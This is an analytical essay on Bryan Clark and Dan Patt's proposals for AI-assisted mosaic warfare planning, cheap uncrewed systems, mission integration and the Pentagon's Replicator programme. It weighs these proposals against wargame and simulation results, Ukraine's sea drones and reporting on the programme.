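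Trust and deference look the same in such a test. The designers could have separated them by slipping in some bad plans and counting how many the players caught. The players did often question unusual combinations and ask how they would work, which the stand-in software could not explain. Clark and colleagues reply that a real system should show its reasoning, for example by mapping each unit's movements and role. They would also train commanders and use the software only as an adviser at first. They expect people to accept more of its advice as it builds a good record. But a good record against one enemy is weak evidence of how the software will perform against another, particularly one trying to fool it.

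Speed makes careful review harder. If a plan assigns eight units to each of six tasks, a commander with ten minutes to review it has 12.5 seconds for each of the 48 assignments. Clark and colleagues say that human review puts a natural limit on how many tasks a commander can manage. That limit holds only if commanders insist on a proper review while the enemy is moving, and they have a reason not to, because, as Clark and colleagues concede, sending plans back loses some of the speed that is supposed to win the battle.

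In a related complaint, an article in War on the Rocks accuses the Pentagon of reducing "decision advantage" to faster kill chains and modernising control while neglecting command. Clark, Patt and Schramm partly agree, and criticise the Pentagon for using AI merely to speed up existing work. Yet their own games mostly measured control. They counted combinations, actions and minutes, and did not test whether commanders with the software made wiser choices about what to attack.

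The planning software might count as a weapon under the wider definition that Bondar and Mande propose in their CSIS paper, depending on how specific the order is. If the captain names four launchers, the software selects only the attackers. If the captain orders the suppression of all air defences in a valley, the software or the drones must also select the targets, and the case for regulating the whole system becomes much stronger. Clark and colleagues wrote six years before this proposal, and their procedure allows either kind of order.

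Clark and colleagues acknowledge the danger of escalation. Enemy leaders might see a scattered, changing American force as preparation for an attack, or as weakness, and strike first. Allies might see it as a lack of resolve. Clark and colleagues propose keeping familiar ships and brigades alongside the new units, but warn that large formations can also escalate a confrontation.

This is a better answer for peacetime than for war. Once fighting starts, the plan is to overwhelm the enemy's decision-making, partly in the hope that its leaders will look for a way out. But leaders who can't tell what is happening may mistake a limited attack for an unlimited one, or struggle to halt their own forces. The wargames provide no evidence about this risk because their designers chose conflicts that were unlikely to grow into a large war. The designers also left the case where both sides use such software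 to later research.

### Patt's 2026 interview with Emil Michael

Patt took up AI in targeting again on 12 June 2026, when he interviewed Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, at Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). His remarks as interviewer are a limited guide to his views. He said the department has to think "a lot harder about risk" when it uses AI for targeting than when it gives office staff a chatbot, and he asked whether targeting teams were still experimenting with AI or already using it in operations. His questions about office use covered models that make things up and staff who hand their thinking over to them. He also challenged Michael's claim that the previous administration had no real AI strategy, saying he had printed out the strategy and read it.

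Patt brought up the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the department use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He said this sounded like "a pretty reasonable request" to the average American, and asked for the department's side. Later he summarized Michael's view that accountability should come through the law and the democratic process, not through a private company that checks every use, but he did not say whether he agreed.

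Michael said that people choose the targets, with a specialist group drawing up target lists independently of AI. Software can then suggest when to strike, given the weather and the positions of American and allied forces. He contrasted this with China, which he thinks might use AI in place of human judgment because its leaders distrust their generals. On autonomous weapons, he described defensive cases in which people might be too slow, such as a swarm of thousands of drones attacking a base or a hypersonic missile ten minutes from an American city.

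When people make the target list, it is clear who judged a bridge or a headquarters building, but not who judged a launcher that moved after the list was finished. Patt did not ask about that. When Michael told a reporter that the military was mainly using AI for drudgery such as drafting orders and repositioning supplies, Patt said this was "almost a little disappointing" because he would like to imagine a more automated, science-fiction future. The remark was light, but it fits his long-standing interest in having machines do more than paperwork.

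In his last answer, Michael said the department would use AI "much differently" in a major conflict over Taiwan and could take much more risk if it had to. The event ended before anyone could ask whether people would still draw up the target lists.

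## Why Patt wants simpler uncrewed systems that depend on others

Planning software that recombines units, as mosaic warfare proposes, has little to offer a force with few units to recombine. In 2023 Patt and Clark, in *Unalone and Unafraid*, described the uncrewed vehicles that could fill out such a force. Each would be cheap, do only a few things and rely on other vehicles for the rest. Their reasoning has five steps:

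1. US forces need many ways of doing the same job, so that they can absorb losses and China's planners can't predict them.
2. That takes numbers, because a small fleet can't serve several kill chains at once or keep fighting for long.
3. Large numbers are affordable only if each vehicle is cheap.
4. A cheap vehicle can perform only a few functions and carry little to defend itself.
5. Such vehicles must work in teams with others, crewed and uncrewed, so the Pentagon needs a routine way of putting teams together.

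Without that routine, they warn, the services will only be able to swap single uncrewed vehicles for crewed ones in jobs they already do.

### Numbers, cost and dependence

Adding more drones helps only if they differ from one another, because identical drones that use the same type of radio share a weakness. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Clark (2023), appearing without Patt, said that China would fight close to home and could field targets more cheaply than the United States could hit them. A contest of quantity alone therefore favours China.

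A narrow function doesn't guarantee a low price, which weakens the argument. The Switchblade 600 does little more than search, dive and explode, yet it costs well over $100,000, according to Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*. Ukrainian forces buy drones for the same purpose for as little as $300. The Switchblade's longer range and heavier warhead explain only part of the gap.

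Splitting a job among several vehicles creates more ways for it to fail. Suppose a strike needs five specialised vehicles, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of surviving and working. The chance that all five do so is only 59 percent (0.9⁵). Sending two of each raises the team's chance of success to 95 percent but requires ten vehicles. If one self-contained aircraft could do the whole job, the team would be cheaper only if each vehicle cost less than a tenth as much as that aircraft. The calculation also assumes that a spare can immediately take over from a lost vehicle of the same type, which the Pentagon finds difficult.

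Drones that rarely contact their operators are still exposed to jamming if they depend on constant communication with other machines. Clark and Patt write in a 2023 article that cheap uncrewed vehicles will depend more than crewed ones on machine-to-machine communication for direction, awareness and supply. A year earlier, they had praised Ukrainian troops for using drones in ways that needed less radio contact.

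### Changing the workflow instead of the machine

The Pentagon usually develops equipment through systems engineering. Officials forecast a future war, work out what the force will need, write requirements and pay companies to build something that meets them. Patt and Clark say this makes sense for a military with plenty of time and a large technological lead, and that the United States can't count on either against China. They would keep it for crewed ships and other long-term investments. For uncrewed systems they propose mission integration, which starts with a commander's current problem and adapts tactics to existing vehicles.

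They take the idea from commercial robotics, where Patt ran a company. Clark's testimony gives the fullest version. A warehouse owner could try to build a robot that walks to a shelf, recognises an item and picks it up, but software that does this reliably has proved hard to develop. Or the owner could buy simple robotic carts that bring the shelves to a worker, who recognises and picks the items. The cart only has to move from one place to another when a central computer directs it. Clark adds that the owner of humanlike robots pays in proportion to output, while carts make each existing worker more productive, so costs rise more slowly until the workers are picking as fast as they can.

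By this standard, the Navy's Large Unmanned Surface Vessel was like the humanlike robot. The Navy wanted it to serve as a spare missile magazine on deployments lasting months. At nearly $300 million, each ship would have cost a third as much as a new frigate. Clark and Patt note that the Navy now expects to keep operators aboard most of the time. The Navy also gave up on months-long patrols for its Orca undersea vehicle, which will make shorter trips to lay mines. They complain that the services bring people back in only after a programme has fallen short, when they could have planned to include them from the start.

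Clark explains the technical limit by comparing how many things a machine must control with how long it must work unattended. A land mine controls one thing, its response to contact, and lasts about 50 years. A driverless car controls many things and handles short trips in well-mapped cities. When a job requires a machine to do complex work for a long time, he would reduce either the complexity or the time. For instance, the Air Force's planned drone wingmen could jam enemy radars instead of fighting their way into defended airspace to drop bombs.

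### A submarine hunt in six functions

Patt and Clark divide mission integration into six functions. Clark's testimony contains a slightly different version, with diagrams of a hunt for submarines passing through an area that the Navy wants to close. The equipment in his diagrams fits the six functions as follows:

| Function | In the submarine hunt |
|---|---|
| Problem definition | A regional commander reports that enemy submarines are getting through |
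| Solution development and experimentation | Analysts simulate combinations of seabed sensors, uncrewed boats, drones and patrol aircraft, then test the promising ones |
| Material procurement | Officials obtain existing vehicles and a few additions, such as a new towed sonar |
| Digital integration | Programmers connect the parts, so that a seabed detection sends a drone to drop floating sensors, which guide an uncrewed boat that trails the submarine |
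| Resourcing and requirements | Officials fund the work and use the test results to justify buying more |
| Operational refinement | Crews use the prototype in the field and report what to change |

Clark expects the functions to overlap, with lessons from the field leading to new experiments. No vehicle in the hunt finds, follows and sinks the submarine by itself. In one version, a crewed P-8A patrol aircraft commands the team and drops the torpedo. In another, a headquarters commands and an armed MQ-9B drone attacks.

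This is a favourable case because the seabed sensors can wait for the submarine to come to them. The boats and drones are designed with little self-defence, so they would have a harder time if enemy aircraft were hunting them.

The method also limits how much software engineers must write. Linking every pair in a force of 1,000 different systems would take 499,500 connections, whereas a team of eight needs at most 28. Clark says the Pentagon wrongly assumed in its strategy for joint command and control that everything would eventually have to connect, and he would integrate only the teams that have proved useful. But mosaic warfare relies on commanders forming unexpected teams in the middle of a battle, and they can form fewer of them if engineers have connected only the teams that passed a test.

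Patt and Clark propose four reforms, one of which is meant to ease this conflict through shared software interfaces. The Pentagon would appoint "ecosystem" managers to own the interfaces and check that each company's product works with them. It would also make the six functions a formal process, create an Innovation Office with its own money and a say over requirements, and appoint "DevOps" managers to take part in experiments and contract for what the teams need.

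### Learning from Ukraine's sea drones

Patt and Clark also conclude from the war in Ukraine that troops who have many cheap uncrewed systems invent new ways to fight. A team that loses a drone in a failed experiment can try something else the following week, whereas losing a frigate would end the captain's career and perhaps kill a hundred people.

In *The Quick and the Dead*, published on 16 March 2026, Clark, Crone and Patt turned this lesson into a theory of military advantage, which they call "Adaptation in Contact". Fighting produces data, engineers use it to change software, tactics or equipment, and the force receives the changes before the enemy can respond. Their main example is Ukraine's sea drones. Operators and engineers studied telemetry from each engagement and kept altering the drones' hulls, payloads and autonomy. A small force with no wonder weapon kept Russia's Black Sea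 Fleet out of open water and destroyed ships inside defended ports.

Patt's earlier emphasis, in the 2020 wargames, was on quick planning during a battle. Clark, Crone and Patt instead argue that the advantage comes from how quickly a whole force can change between battles. Three barriers slow the US military down: the distance between those who fight and those who buy equipment, the legal separation of operations and intelligence, and budgets based on predicted needs. They want "digital rails" to get around these barriers, including simulators for testing changes and secure channels that deliver software updates to front-line units within hours.

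They say their analysis shows that a force that adapts faster can decisively beat one with better firepower. The war on land suggests that the gap in learning speed has to be large, since Ukraine and Russia have kept copying each other's advances and neither has held a lead for long. At sea, Russia adapted too slowly, but it also had a limited number of ships and couldn't bring in replacements because Turkey had closed its straits to the warring navies. The Black Sea campaign is therefore good evidence that rapid adaptation helps, but weaker evidence that it can decide a war against an enemy that also adapts and can replace its losses.

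### Uncrewed aircraft in a war over Taiwan

In February 2026, *Flipping the Script* (Walton and Patt, 2026) offered the Air Force a more concrete proposal, an "Edge Force" of small mobile units that would be stationed on allied territory near China and operate without runways. The units would have truck-launched anti-ship weapons, surveillance balloons, very long-range air defence missiles, and uncrewed aircraft for attack or jamming. Bombers and other long-range forces would strike from farther away, and the rest of the Air Force would work from dispersed and better-protected airfields.

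They simulated how four versions of the Air Force would fare against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in about 2035. The first follows current plans. The second spends roughly $100 billion more over a decade, partly on nearly 500 extra aircraft. The third spends the same additional amount on their "balanced" design, and the fourth adopts the most valuable parts of that design with no extra money and about 200 fewer aircraft than planned.

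| Result | Current plan | More aircraft | Balanced | Balanced, no extra money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China establishes a landing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chinese amphibious lifts (threshold: 322) | 380 | 341 | 139 | 205 |
| Effects chains the force can form | 715 | 896 | 2,631 | 1,148 |
| US aircraft destroyed | 14% | 16% | 6% | 13% |
| Chinese aircraft destroyed | 1% | 1% | 22% | 9% |
| US airfields usable by fighters at the end | 45% | 35% | 95% | 75% |

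The second and third forces cost the same, so money doesn't explain the difference between their results. That makes the comparison fairer than the 2020 wargames, in which the winning team also had more planners. But the balanced force differs in many ways, so these results don't isolate what its uncrewed aircraft contributed. Most of the American aircraft lost by the first two forces were hit at their airfields, so better-defended airfields could explain much of the balanced force's improvement, even if every aircraft had a pilot.

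Walton and Patt put the Edge Force, with its runway-free drones, in the first group of their spending priorities. Buying more fighters, "uncrewed and crewed", comes last, after munitions, tankers and readiness. Patt is evidently not arguing that the Air Force should buy uncrewed aircraft wherever it can, since an uncrewed fighter that needs the same vulnerable runway as a crewed one solves little.

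### Distance and endurance

Ukraine's sea drones were 5 to 8 metres long and worked close to home. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an article against copying them for the Royal Navy. Ukraine needed only sea denial, which means stopping Russia from using the water, because it could bring in weapons by land and its grain ships could stay close to the coast. Britain needs sea control, which means keeping the sea open for its own ships, and this requires vessels that can stay out for long periods. The large uncrewed ships that Britain plans may be 80 to 100 metres long, and nobody has yet solved the practical problems of running such vessels for long periods, particularly under jamming.

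In the Pacific, the objection applies only to some missions. Stopping an invasion fleet is sea denial, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour would cross it in 52 minutes. The same drone would need 18 hours from the American base on Guam, roughly 2,700 kilometres away. Supplying the forces that launch the drones is a sea control mission, over distances that Ukraine never faced.

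Walton and Patt deal with distance by putting the Edge Force in place before the war. The drones then don't have to fly far, so they can stay small and cheap, but this requires an ally's permission and leaves the units within easy reach of Chinese weapons. The units must hide, defend themselves and receive fuel and ammunition under attack. Walton and Patt write that unless the Pentagon fixes shortages in Army air defence and bulk fuel, "it is reasonable to expect defeat in a major war". The cheap systems therefore depend on some very expensive ones, and a fair cost comparison has to include both.

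Mission integration also has a weakness over long distances. It relies on vehicles that commanders already have, but new tactics can't make a short-range drone fly another 2,000 kilometres. If no ally offers a launch site, someone has to carry the drone forward or develop a larger one, and developing a larger one leads back to the slow, costly programmes that Patt and Clark want to avoid.

### Replicator

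In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Clark and Patt welcomed it but warned that it could become "another failed Pentagon science project" if it didn't integrate existing systems to solve commanders' current problems.

The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by summer 2025, a figure that comes from one former defence official. Hegseth had told Congress in June 2025 that the programme had made "enormous strides", and a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center says the Defense Innovation Unit, the office in charge, reported being on track. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, because the Pentagon has been secretive about Replicator from the beginning, as DefenseScoop (2025)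 notes, and even members of Congress have struggled to get information.

Responsible Statecraft summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into what went wrong. Some of the findings support Clark and Patt. The military had trouble connecting the new systems to its existing command structures and buying software that could direct large numbers of different drones. Other findings have little to do with integration. Some systems were unreliable, and some cost too much or took too long to build in quantity. A few were unfinished, or existed only as concepts, when officials chose them.

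Poor integration can explain why drones from different companies wouldn't work together, but not why factories delivered hundreds instead of thousands. Clark anticipated this shortfall in October 2023, when he told Congress there was little evidence that industry could produce thousands of useful systems in two years, because the Pentagon had bought too few to encourage companies to expand. He added that production "is not the biggest problem", but it probably was for the number of drones delivered, which is how the Pentagon defined success. However, the choice of unfinished systems broke Clark and Patt's rule of starting with what already exists, and the results support the rule.

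Retired general David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan come closer to Clark and Patt's diagnosis. In a Foreign Affairs essay that the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya describes, they argue that Replicator bought hardware without working out how autonomous formations would fight. Their argument strongly supports mission integration as a remedy, but the Pentagon never ran Replicator that way, so the programme didn't test it. In a Belfer Center history, people who watched earlier reforms from inside the department also blame changing requirements, direction from Congress and cultural resistance. An Innovation Office might steady the requirements, but it would still face Congress and the services' habits.

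The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a newer Pentagon organisation, has since taken over Replicator's work. The White House requested $54.6 billion for it for fiscal 2027, about 240 times its initial allocation the year before, according to PureSource News, though most of the money depends on a separate spending bill. Analysts cited in a 2026 Small Wars Journal article warn that the United States is still focused on buying drones while its adversaries master the software that commands them. Each service still builds its own command software, even though the Pentagon chose Maven as a common system in March. The analysts want the government to own the software layer that coordinates the drones, much as Patt and Clark in 2023 wanted it to own the interfaces.
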